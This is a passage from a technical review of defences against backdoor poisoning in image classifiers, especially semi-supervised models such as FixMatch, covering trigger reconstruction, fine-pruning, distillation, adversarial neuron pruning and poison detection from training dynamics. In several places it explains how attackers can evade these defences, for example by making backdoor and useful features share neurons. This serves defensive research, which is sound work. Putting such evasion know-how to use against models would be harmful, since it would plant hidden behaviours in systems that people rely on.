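Later methods search for triggers that a small set of pixels cannot describe. *UNICORN* (2023) argues that older methods fail because they define every trigger as a mask and pattern over pixels. A mask and pattern cannot reproduce attacks such as WaNet, which slightly warps the image, or BppAttack, which reduces the precision of its colour values. UNICORN searches for triggers in several spaces, including pixels, signals and the network's internal features. This might help find the repeating triggers used against semi-supervised models. Such a trigger covers every pixel but can consist of only a few frequencies, so a mask over frequencies could be small.

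FeatureRE, the method in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), moves the mask inside the network. It assumes that a trigger gives certain internal features the same values whatever the image shows. Triggered images should therefore fall in the set

$$H = \{\,a \mid m \odot a = m \odot t\,\}$$

where $a$ is an image's list of features, $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and $t$ holds their values under the trigger. The search trains a function $F$ that may alter the whole image. It calculates $t$ by averaging the selected features over a small set of clean images altered by $F$, and it limits the size of $m$.

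FeatureRE therefore assumes that the trigger has a small effect inside the network, rather than a small area in the image. A clean-label backdoor could violate this assumption too. If the trigger makes a frog's features resemble those of an ordinary horse, its effect may be spread over all the features the model uses to recognise horses.

BTI-DBF and BAN also work with internal features, looking for a mask that separates those the model needs to classify clean images from those that serve the backdoor. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) applied this analysis to supervised models and found prominent backdoor features for several attacks, including WaNet and BppAttack, but not for Grond, the attack it introduces. The analysis used 1% of the training data with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 that would be 500 labelled images, five times as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues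 gave FixMatch, so the shortage of labels is again a problem.

Other methods have fewer requirements than Neural Cleanse. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes SmoothInv as reconstructing a trigger from noisy copies of a single clean image. DECREE, from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), works on encoders, which represent images without assigning them to classes. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean encoders, but the true triggers in these examples were white squares. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers for models trained on images paired with text. The method still uses a mask and pattern, but the paper states that it can handle triggers spread over the whole image.

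*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a faint, clean-label, whole-image trigger against a broad range of defences in supervised learning. None consistently removed the backdoor without substantially damaging the model's usefulness. This finding is about defences in general, not trigger reconstruction in particular.

Neural Cleanse thus meets the first condition for transfer, since a defender can run the search without training labels and can probably use predicted labels for the repair. With or without labels, its premise is doubtful for whole-image triggers and more plausible for triggers made of a few small patches. The third condition remains untested until somebody repairs a semi-supervised model with a reconstructed trigger and then measures the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

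## Pruning, fine-tuning and distillation of a trained model

A defender who cannot find the trigger may still be able to repair the model. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little longer on clean labelled images to try to remove the backdoor. Other methods remove neurons or train the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself.

When researchers tried these repairs on semi-supervised models, most of the backdoor survived. In principle, whether the rest of the training data had labels should matter little, because the repairs need only the finished model and some clean labelled images. Carlini expected this to hold for fine-tuning, given enough clean data. The backdoors can be just as strong as in supervised learning. Connor and Emanuele report average attack success rates of up to 96.9% from poisoned unlabelled images.

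### Removing quiet neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested fine-tuning on backdoored models that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Fine-tuning erased the face backdoor completely, but only reduced the spoken-digit backdoor's success rate from 77.0% to 43.5%.

Their explanation is that clean inputs do not activate the neurons responsible for the backdoor. In the networks they tested, a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ turns an input $x$ into the output $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

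$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\;\mathbb{1}(w \cdot x + b > 0)\;x$$

The middle factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, this factor is 0 for every clean input, so fine-tuning doesn't change its weights.

Fine-pruning therefore removes such neurons first. A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning a filter that scans the whole image for one kind of feature. The method has four steps:

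1. Run clean images through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Liu and colleagues used 4% when they tested pruning alone.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean labelled images to recover the lost accuracy.

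The first neurons to go usually responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and the next ones responded only to the trigger. Attack success collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer was gone, while clean accuracy had barely changed. The full method gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
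| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack had no target class and any wrong answer counted as a success, which partly explains its higher figures.

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that the backdoor and the useful features occupy different neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training run can make this assumption false by concentrating both in the same neurons. Pruning then had no effect on the backdoor in a face-recognition model until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning still removed that backdoor because clean images activated the shared neurons, so training could change them.

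An attacker who only adds unlabelled images cannot choose which neurons the backdoor uses, but clean-label poison may still make it share neurons with normal classification. If the trigger appears only on horses, the model may learn it as another feature of horses and process it with many of the same neurons. Pruning would then damage the model's ability to recognise horses before it removed the backdoor.

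### Imitating a fine-tuned copy

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the defence of the same name. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images to obtain the teacher, then trains the original model as the student on the same images.

The student imitates where in the image the teacher responds. If a layer has $C$ channels and $F_i$ is the activation map of channel $i$, the attention map is

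$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

This produces one picture with high values wherever the layer responds strongly. In a backdoored model, those values concentrate on the trigger if one is present. The student minimises

$$H\big(y, p_S(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T^{\,l})}{\lVert A(F_T^{\,l})\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S^{\,l})}{\lVert A(F_S^{\,l})\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

where $p_S(x)$ is the student's prediction, $F_T^{\,l}$ and $F_S^{\,l}$ are the teacher's and student's activations at layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the imitation. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

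They argue that the attention map gives backdoor neurons extra gradient even when clean data do not activate them. This cannot be true of a neuron that outputs exactly zero on every clean image, because the formula above gives it zero gradient whatever the loss. It could be true of neurons that respond weakly to clean images, which may include many backdoor neurons.

With 5% of the clean training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.0% to 7.2%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 37.4% and fine-pruning to 67.0%. All three methods lowered clean accuracy by about three points. With 1% of the data, distillation reduced the success rate to 35.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

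Fine-pruning did much worse here than in the original tests. Li and colleagues suspect their network was too small for it. The last convolutional layer had few neurons, so useful and backdoor functions probably shared them.

### Pruning neurons that are easy to disturb

A neuron's activity is only a rough guide to whether it belongs to a backdoor. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and search for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ that most increase the loss on clean images. In backdoored models, most of the clean images that these changes caused the model to misclassify were assigned to the target class.

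For example, suppose that a neuron has $w \cdot x = 1.0$ on a clean image and $b = -1.2$. The sum is $-0.2$, so the neuron outputs 0. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the search can raise $w \cdot x$ to 1.4 and change $b$ to $-0.72$. The neuron then outputs 0.68, much as it might if the trigger were present.

Adversarial neuron pruning then looks for a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, that keeps the network accurate under such disturbances:

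$$\min_{m}\;\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi}\, L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\; (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the whole network, $L$ is the loss on the clean labelled images, and $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against stability. At the end, the defender removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, which Wu and Wang set at 0.2. They do not fine-tune afterwards.

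The method needs little data because it has few values to learn. The ResNet-18 network used in most of the experiments has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. The method pruned 233 neurons, about 5% of the total, to remove one backdoor triggered by noise across the whole image.

### How many clean images a repair needs

Wu and Wang also measured how the effectiveness of each repair depends on how many clean labelled images are available. Before any repair, the attack success rate averaged 97.6% and clean accuracy averaged 94.0% across six backdoors on CIFAR-10.

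| Clean images | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1% (87.1%) | 2.2% (86.7%) | 1.9% (93.5%) |
| 500 | 12.4% (90.5%) | 21.3% (92.0%) | 1.2% (92.5%) |
| 50 | 43.6% (88.9%) | 34.2% (90.4%) | 2.1% (87.5%) |

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning all nearly eliminated the backdoors. With 50, only adversarial neuron pruning did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning preserved more accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000, perhaps because a model can fit a small set without changing much. That would also explain why more of the backdoor remained with 500.

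Shejwalkar and colleagues used a trusted labelled set of 100 images in most of their semi-supervised tests. Li and colleagues used 2,500 in their main experiment. Liu and colleagues assume that the defender has a held-out validation set but do not give its size.

Some repairs still work when clean images are scarce. Wu and Wang tested a backdoor planted by clean-label poisoning with a wave pattern over the whole image. Of the attacks they tested, this is the closest to those that succeed in semi-supervised learning. With 50 clean images, fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 94.3% to 12.6%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 0.1%. The match is imperfect because the attacker poisoned 80% of the target class, compared with 2% in the attack on FixMatch. A model that has rarely seen the class without the trigger may learn more from a few clean examples.

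The whole-image noise trigger, planted with dirty-label poison, was far harder to remove. With 50 images, fine-tuning and fine-pruning left its success rate at about 100%, while adversarial neuron pruning reduced it to 5.7%.

The choice of network can matter even more than the number of images. After fine-pruning, a wave-pattern backdoor still had a 74.3% success rate when Li and colleagues used 2,500 images, but only 0.3% when Wu and Wang used 500. For BadNets, the rates were 99.7% and 5.3%. Li and colleagues used a small WideResNet, whereas Wu and Wang used the larger ResNet-18. The networks that Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were also WideResNets, with 1.47 million weights. They may therefore have had few spare neurons for a backdoor to occupy, which would make fine-pruning less effective regardless of where the labels came from.

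### Tests on semi-supervised models

Shejwalkar and colleagues applied three of these repairs to models poisoned with their whole-image trigger, using the labelled training images as the clean data. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is clean accuracy:

| Dataset and algorithm | Labels | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
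| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 100 | 88.1% / 93.5% | 81.5% / 92.9% | 82.6% / 91.7% | 64.0% / 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 100 | 84.3% / 90.6% | 76.8% / 90.7% | 81.8% / 88.9% | 61.3% / 87.1% |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 100 | 97.1% / 94.5% | 95.2% / 93.4% | 98.1% / 95.1% | 92.1% / 82.3% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 250 | 83.7% / 93.2% | 79.4% / 92.1% | 80.8% / 92.8% | 80.4% / 84.3% |

Distillation did best on CIFAR-10, but the FixMatch model still classified about 5,760 of the 9,000 triggered test images as the target class, and it lost 5.1 points of clean accuracy. Distillation worked poorly on SVHN, where it lowered the FixMatch model's accuracy by 12.2 points and attack success by only 5.0.

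Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to poor teachers. The fine-tuned SVHN model still had an attack success rate of 95.2%, so a student that imitated a similar model would learn to respond similarly to the trigger. In the supervised tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning removed more than half of the backdoor on average before distillation began.

The fine-pruning results are harder to interpret. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that the method had to remove so many neurons that fine-tuning could not restore clean accuracy. Yet in their table, clean accuracy falls by at most 1.8 points, and it rises on SVHN with FixMatch. The text may describe heavier pruning that they tried and rejected, while the table reports pruning light enough to preserve accuracy, which therefore left most of the backdoor in place.

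They also report that the attack success rate on SVHN with FixMatch stayed above 80% after they had pruned 80% of the neurons. Some of the backdoors that Liu and colleagues studied also survived until about four fifths of the layer was gone, so the more telling difference is in clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' models kept almost all of theirs at that point, whereas heavy pruning ruined the semi-supervised models. One would expect this damage if the backdoor and the useful features shared neurons.

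The fine-tuning results depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Shejwalkar and colleagues tuned it within their 10% limit on lost accuracy, and found that larger reductions in attack success came with larger losses of accuracy. The best-known result, 81.5% for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, came with a loss of only 0.6 points. They do not report how far attack success would have fallen with a loss of five or eight points.

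In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning on 50 clean images at a learning rate of 0.01 left BadNets with an 82.6% success rate. Doubling the learning rate reduced this to 16.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 82.1%. Fine-tuning may therefore be able to remove more of a semi-supervised backdoor than the table indicates, if the defender can accept the loss of accuracy, as some would.

### The same repairs in a later study

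*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* compares its defence with the same three repairs and with anti-backdoor learning, which acts during training. It tests FixMatch models on four datasets with two triggers, the one from Shejwalkar and colleagues and a frequency trigger. Not all of its figures are new, so it is a less broad replication of the 2023 results than it first appears.

The SVHN row for the first trigger repeats every number from the earlier table, including the undefended model's, so it adds no evidence. The paper does say that it includes some of the original results.

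The STL-10 rows have a more serious problem, because all eight figures for the four existing defences are identical for the two triggers, although the figures for the undefended models differ slightly. Two experiments would almost never agree to a tenth of a point on eight measurements, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Readers cannot tell from the paper which attack the figures belong to.

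In this comparison, the undefended attack success rate on CIFAR-100 is also the same for both triggers, at 91.8%, but elsewhere the paper gives 90.3% for the frequency trigger. The repaired models' figures differ between triggers, so the table below includes them with the 90.3% baseline. Clean accuracy again follows the slash.

| Dataset and trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Distillation |
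|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole-image pattern | 93.8% / 94.2% | 86.5% / 90.7% | 80.6% / 91.5% | 59.8% / 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 90.2% / 94.8% | 77.2% / 90.4% | 79.4% / 91.5% | 44.9% / 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100, whole-image pattern | 91.8% / 71.1% | 79.4% / 64.3% | 80.9% / 65.9% | 70.2% / 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 90.3% / 70.8% | 84.2% / 64.9% | 77.3% / 62.1% | 82.3% / 59.1% |
| SVHN, frequency | 84.6% / 93.8% | 87.1% / 94.0% | 82.2% / 94.3% | 77.4% / 90.9% |

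These results agree with the earlier ones. Distillation is usually the most effective repair, but its best result leaves a 44.9% attack success rate and lowers clean accuracy by 11.8 points. Fine-tuning made the frequency trigger slightly more effective on SVHN. The replication is fairly convincing for CIFAR-10, which has new figures for both triggers, but weaker for SVHN.

### Why more labels made little difference

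*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* attributes the failure of existing defences to the scarcity of labels, but its own CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation poorly. It used 4,000 labelled images, forty times as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues used in the corresponding experiment, yet distillation still left 59.8%, compared with 64.0% in their experiment, and fine-tuning left more of the backdoor than it had in theirs. Li and colleagues needed only 2,500 images to reduce six supervised backdoors to an average of 7.2%.

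One possible reason is that the semi-supervised model has already learned the labelled images. FixMatch uses 64 of them in each training step. Over 200,000 steps, it uses each image about 128,000 times if there are 100 labelled images, and about 3,200 times if there are 4,000. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw class scores is $p - y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, the gradient's entry for that class is $-0.40$. At 0.999, it is only $-0.001$, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights.

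Wu and Wang avoided this problem by holding out 10% of the training data and taking their clean images from it. Fine-tuning a poisoned FixMatch model on 100 labelled images it has never seen would show how much this matters. A defender might find it worthwhile to label another 100 images just for the repair.

Strong augmentation may also make the backdoor harder to remove. A model that has learned to respond to separate fragments of the trigger may use many different neurons for them, which would protect the backdoor from pruning and from small changes to the weights. Supervised models trained with strong augmentation would be affected too, but neither study tried the repairs on such a model with the same trigger. The low success of the repairs therefore does not prove that semi-supervised training itself is responsible.

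### Repair with few labels

Much of the work in these methods does not require labels. Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their activity, so the defender could use the whole unlabelled pool for that step. Poisoned images in the pool should have little effect on the ranking. If a backdoor neuron outputs 5 on a poisoned image and 0 on a clean one, and 100 of 50,000 images are poisoned, its average activation is 0.01, which still places it among the least active neurons.

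Deciding when to stop pruning is harder. With 100 labelled images, a single mistake changes measured accuracy by one percentage point, and accuracy on images the model has learned may stay high after accuracy on other images has begun to fall. The defender could instead measure how often the pruned and original models make the same prediction on unlabelled images. But none of this would help if the backdoor shares its neurons with useful features.

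The defender could fine-tune the model using its own predictions as labels. A random sample of 5,000 images from the pool would include about ten poisoned ones, and the model would probably label all of them as the target class. Ten may be too few to preserve the backdoor through a short fine-tuning run, but this is untested. Since most of the labels would match what the model already outputs, the gradients could again be too small to change it much.

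In distillation, the student needs labels only for the cross-entropy term, because the attention maps can come from any image. A shortage of labels mainly limits the teacher. Li and colleagues also tried a teacher with no backdoor to pass on, which had the same architecture and was trained from scratch on 5% of the data. It reached only 61.2% accuracy. Distilling from it cut the BadNets attack success rate to 4.6%, but it also cut the student's accuracy from 85.7% to 74.5%. A teacher trained from scratch on 100 images would be much worse.

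Adversarial neuron pruning looks like the best candidate for a small trusted labelled set. It worked with 50 images in supervised learning, and it removed the clean-label backdoor with the wave pattern, leaving an attack success rate of 2.9%. It may also be less affected when the model already classifies the trusted images correctly, because it perturbs the neurons until the loss on those images rises. Running time should not be an obstacle, since pruning with 500 images took about four minutes on ResNet-18, a tiny fraction of FixMatch's training time.

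Neither semi-supervised study included this method, so its advantage remains a prediction. The main risk is lower accuracy on clean images. The method keeps neurons that help the model classify a supplied set of clean images, and ten pictures of horses may not activate all the features that the model learned from thousands of unlabelled ones.

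## Detecting poison from how the model trains

Repairs remove a backdoor from a finished model. A defender who controls training can instead track how the model learns each image and use that record to look for poisoned ones. These defences rely on the model learning poisoned images differently from clean ones, and semi-supervised learning changes how the two differ.

### Isolating what the model learns first

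The best-known method, anti-backdoor learning, was designed for supervised training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), from the group behind neural attention distillation, is based on the premise that a network learns a trigger sooner than natural features. A horse can appear in many poses and colours, but a trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label.

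To test this, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for every attack, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three, including a clean-label attack that puts a wave pattern over the whole image. Of the nine, this attack is the most similar to those that work on unlabelled data.

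Simply removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because the model soon learns many clean images too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore stops the loss on most images from falling too far. For the first 20 epochs it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x,y) - \gamma\big)\,\ell(x,y)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the training set, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\gamma$ is a threshold of 0.5. Above the threshold, this is ordinary training. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled class a probability of about 0.61, so clean images tend to hover around that level. The model learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss falls through the threshold anyway.

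The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Against BadNets, all the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues left out the threshold.

With 10% poison, isolating 1% of the training set leaves most of the poisoned images behind. Discarding the isolated images and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%. Instead, the method uses them to make the model unlearn the trigger. After 60 epochs of ordinary training on the whole dataset, it spends the last 20 minimising

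$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_b}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where $D_b$ contains the isolated images and $D_c$ the rest. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting "horse" for the isolated images. Since all the poison shares a trigger and a target class, a small sample is enough to break the link.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The wave pattern's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.1%. With only 1% of the data poisoned, it fell from 62.1% to 0.01%. A faint random pattern blended into the whole image was harder to remove and kept a 16.2% success rate. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers mix with the background and resemble patterns in clean images.

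Li and colleagues used data augmentation only in the middle 60 epochs, so the model trained on undistorted images during the search for poison. This matters a great deal for semi-supervised learning.

### No effect on semi-supervised models

Shejwalkar and colleagues applied anti-backdoor learning to four semi-supervised combinations, using their whole-image trigger:

| Dataset and algorithm | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
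|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1% → 89.3% | 93.5% → 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 90.0% |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1% → 97.1% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7% → 84.1% | 93.2% → 93.1% |

The defence never lowered the attack success rate. Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation at least removed part of the backdoor in most of these models.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the defence's failure to strong augmentation. They found that the unsupervised loss was nearly the same on poisoned and clean images throughout training. If a random distortion covers half the horse in an image and shifts its colours, the loss depends heavily on what remains visible, whether or not the image contains a trigger. Ranking images by loss therefore isolates mostly clean ones, which the defence's second stage then makes the model unlearn.

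The explanation fits the plotted losses, but augmentation is probably not the only obstacle. The defence relies on the model learning the trigger first, but a FixMatch model has to recognise the target class before it can pick up the trigger. Turning off augmentation during the search would not change that.

The method also fits poorly with a confidence threshold. FixMatch assigns zero loss to any image whose pseudo-label it rejects, so early in training the images with the lowest losses are those the model is least sure about. A defender would have to exclude these from the ranking. $\mathcal{L}_1$ also discourages the model from giving any class a probability much above 0.61, whereas FixMatch needs 0.95 to accept a pseudo-label. These limits apply to differently distorted copies of the image, so they don't strictly conflict, but they push the model's confidence in opposite directions.

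Even with labels, the premise does not hold for every trigger. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used the loss ranking from anti-backdoor learning to detect poison in supervised training. It found 85.4% of the BadNets images but none of the poison from Narcissus, whose faint pattern resembles features of the target class. They say it missed Narcissus because the loss on those images does not fall unusually early. However, the attack poisoned only 25 images, which would make it hard to detect in any case.

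### Measuring which predictions move together

Carlini designed a detection method for unlabelled data that does not rely on poisoned images having a low loss. It looks for images whose predictions follow one another during training. In normal semi-supervised training, the prediction for an unlabelled image depends slightly on each of many other images. In his attack, a false label spreads along a chain of blended images, so the prediction for each poisoned image depends mainly on its neighbours in the chain.

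The defender trains the model once and records its predictions for every unlabelled image after each epoch. Let $f_k(u)$ be the list of class probabilities for image $u$ after epoch $k$. The change over the next epoch is

$$d_k(u) = f_{k+1}(u) - f_k(u)$$

If $u$ influences $v$, a change in the prediction for $u$ should be followed by a similar change for $v$ one epoch later. Carlini measures this by

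$$I(u,v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-2} \big\lVert d_k(u) - d_{k+1}(v) \big\rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of recorded changes. Despite its name, a low "influence" value means a strong influence.

Suppose the probability of "horse" over four epochs is 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 for one image, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for a second (made-up numbers). The changes between epochs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0 for the first image and 0, 0.4 and 0.3 for the second. Counting only this class, the influence value of the first image on the second is 0, because the second image's changes match the first's with a delay of one epoch. In the other direction, the value is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$, because the first image's changes do not match the second's from the epoch before.

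Each image then gets the average over the five images with which it has the lowest values:

$$\bar{I}(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{v \in N_5(u)} I(u,v)$$

Here $N_5(u)$ is the set of those five images. Using two to ten images gave similar results. The defender removes the images with very low averages and retrains from scratch.

Carlini tested this on a FixMatch model with 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 0.2% poison. The clean images had a mean value of about 0.02, while every poisoned image had a value below 0.0002, and the two groups did not overlap. He found the same separation in eight more runs with FixMatch and MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

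In runs where the attack failed, the method still found all the poison, but it also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. Removing those clean images did not measurably reduce accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other images in CIFAR-10, so training without them makes little difference.

The method roughly doubles the training time, since the first run only collects predictions. Carlini suggests that several rounds might help if a single round does not remove all the poison. He presents the method as a baseline for later defences and expects future attacks to defeat it. For instance, an attacker who knew how it worked could try to make the poisoned images depend on more of the clean ones.

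### Applying the same measure to a backdoor

Carlini's paper does not cover backdoor attacks, and his method is not among the five defences that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested. It therefore seems to be an open question whether the method detects backdoor poison.

Detecting poison from how the model trains may work because the poisoned images share a trigger. Once the model responds to it, training on one of them changes the predictions for the others. Connor and Emanuele saw a tipping point at which the model quickly came to assign nearly all their poisoned images to the target class with confidence. Predictions for clean images should not shift together at that moment.

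Carlini's formula compares changes one epoch apart, because a label takes time to spread along a chain of images. A backdoor has no chain, so the predictions for all the poisoned images may change at once. Suppose the probability of "horse" jumps from 0.30 to 0.98 for two poisoned images in the same epoch and otherwise stays constant. The formula compares each image's jump with an epoch in which the other image's prediction did not change, giving an influence value of $2 \times 0.68^2$, or about 0.92. The two images would look unrelated even though their predictions changed together. If the switch is spread over several epochs, each image is more likely to have others that follow it one epoch later, and the original formula might work. Otherwise, the defender could make a small modification to the formula so that it compares changes in the same epoch.

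Poisoned images whose predicted labels never switch are a bigger problem. If the model recognises a poisoned horse by its ordinary features, the prediction for that image follows those for thousands of clean horses. By the time the trigger starts to matter, the model may already give "horse" a probability of 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a visible change. Clean-label poison works with the label the image would get anyway, so it doesn't involve the switch to a false label that left a trace in Carlini's attack.

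### Dropping images whose pseudo-labels change

Connor and Emanuele propose a simpler rule, which they did not test. A defender might remove images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly during training, in the hope of catching those that strengthen the backdoor. They suggest this because many of their poisoned images had other pseudo-labels before they joined the target class. In their account, poisoned images that the model easily recognises as the target class create a weak link between that class and the trigger. A smaller number of confusing images then force the model to rely on the trigger, because the rest of the picture helps little.

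The tipping point in the experiments supports part of this idea. A sudden switch from a confident "deer" to a confident "horse" should be less common among clean images late in training.

However, the attack success rate rises at about the same time as the labels jump, so by then the model is already learning the backdoor. Dropping the images immediately might stop the backdoor from getting stronger, but retraining from scratch without them would be safer. That requires a second training run, as Carlini's method does.

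Removing only the images that switch would also leave the rest of the poison in place. Connor and Emanuele tested an attack that used only ordinary target-class images with a visible trigger, and no confusing images. Its average success rate against FixMatch was 73.7%, although results varied widely between target classes and were poor for cars and ships. Removing the confusing images might be enough to keep the backdoor weak for those two classes, but for others the remaining poison could probably plant it alone.

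In some cases the rule might help the attacker. Connor and Emanuele found that an attack failed when too many poisoned images had confident labels from other classes, because the trigger no longer pointed to a single class. In one test, an otherwise successful attack failed when a quarter of its 500 poisoned images had such labels. If the labels of those images changed often, a defender who removed them would leave the 375 that work.

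Clean images change their pseudo-labels too. A large share of a FixMatch model's early pseudo-labels are wrong, because the model has had little training, and they later change. The poisoned horse images of Shejwalkar and colleagues drifted towards "horse" in this way, and clean horse images must do much the same. It would be hard to tell the two apart by examining one image at a time. Counting how many images switch to each class in a short period might work better, because a backdoor should produce a burst of switches to one class.

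### Forcing poisoned and clean images apart

The methods so far wait for a difference to appear during training. ASSET, by Pan and colleagues, tries to create one. It trains a separate detector with a small base set of clean images, which need no labels. The detector learns to give a low loss to the base set and a high loss to the suspect data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

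Here $D_b$ is now the base set, $D$ is the suspect data and $f_\theta$ is the detector. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the base set, so the two terms push their loss in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. Nothing in the base set resembles the trigger, so only the second term affects the poisoned images, and their loss rises.

For unlabelled data, the loss is the variance of the detector's raw class scores:

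$$\mathcal{L}(f(x)) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big(f(x)_i - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the number of classes and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average score. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. The detector thus learns to produce flat scores for clean images and uneven ones for poisoned images, and no label enters the calculation.

This simple version fails when there is little poison, because clean images then dominate the second term. It also fails when the model learns the trigger slowly, because the detector then has to train for so long that it memorises individual images and gives all the suspect data a high loss. Both conditions are likely in semi-supervised learning.

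Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner step. They first train an ordinary model on the poisoned data. For each batch, they then train a small network to distinguish the base set from the suspect images using that model's outputs. The detector raises the loss only on the suspect images that the small network classifies with the most confidence. The inner step resembles DePuD, which also searches for images that differ from a trusted set, but ASSET uses the result only as a first guess.

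At the end, the defender sets aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a normal distribution to the losses of the rest, and removes every image whose loss is too high for that distribution. This assumes that no more than half the data is poisoned, but the defender does not need to know the actual share.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 in three settings: supervised learning, self-supervised learning (followed by training a small classifier on labelled images) and transfer learning (where an existing model is trained further on a new labelled dataset). The table gives the average share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly removed:

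| Method | Supervised | Self-supervised | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 95.8% / 1.5% | 95.0% / 0.5% | 97.2% / 0.5% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 60.4% / 3.2% | 10.7% / 5.5% | 54.7% / 14.5% |
| Activation clustering | 48.9% / 32.0% | 17.8% / 26.1% | 30.3% / 40.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 51.9% / 3.6% | 0.6% / 5.8% | 46.7% / 15.6% |

After removal and retraining, the average attack success rate fell from 94.3% to 2.7% in supervised learning and from 86.6% to 9.6% in transfer learning. ASSET was the only method that reliably found the Narcissus images. It detected 92% of them and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%.

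Semi-supervised learning was not among the three settings. This is easy to miss because Pan and colleagues use "SSL" for self-supervised learning, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use it for semi-supervised learning.

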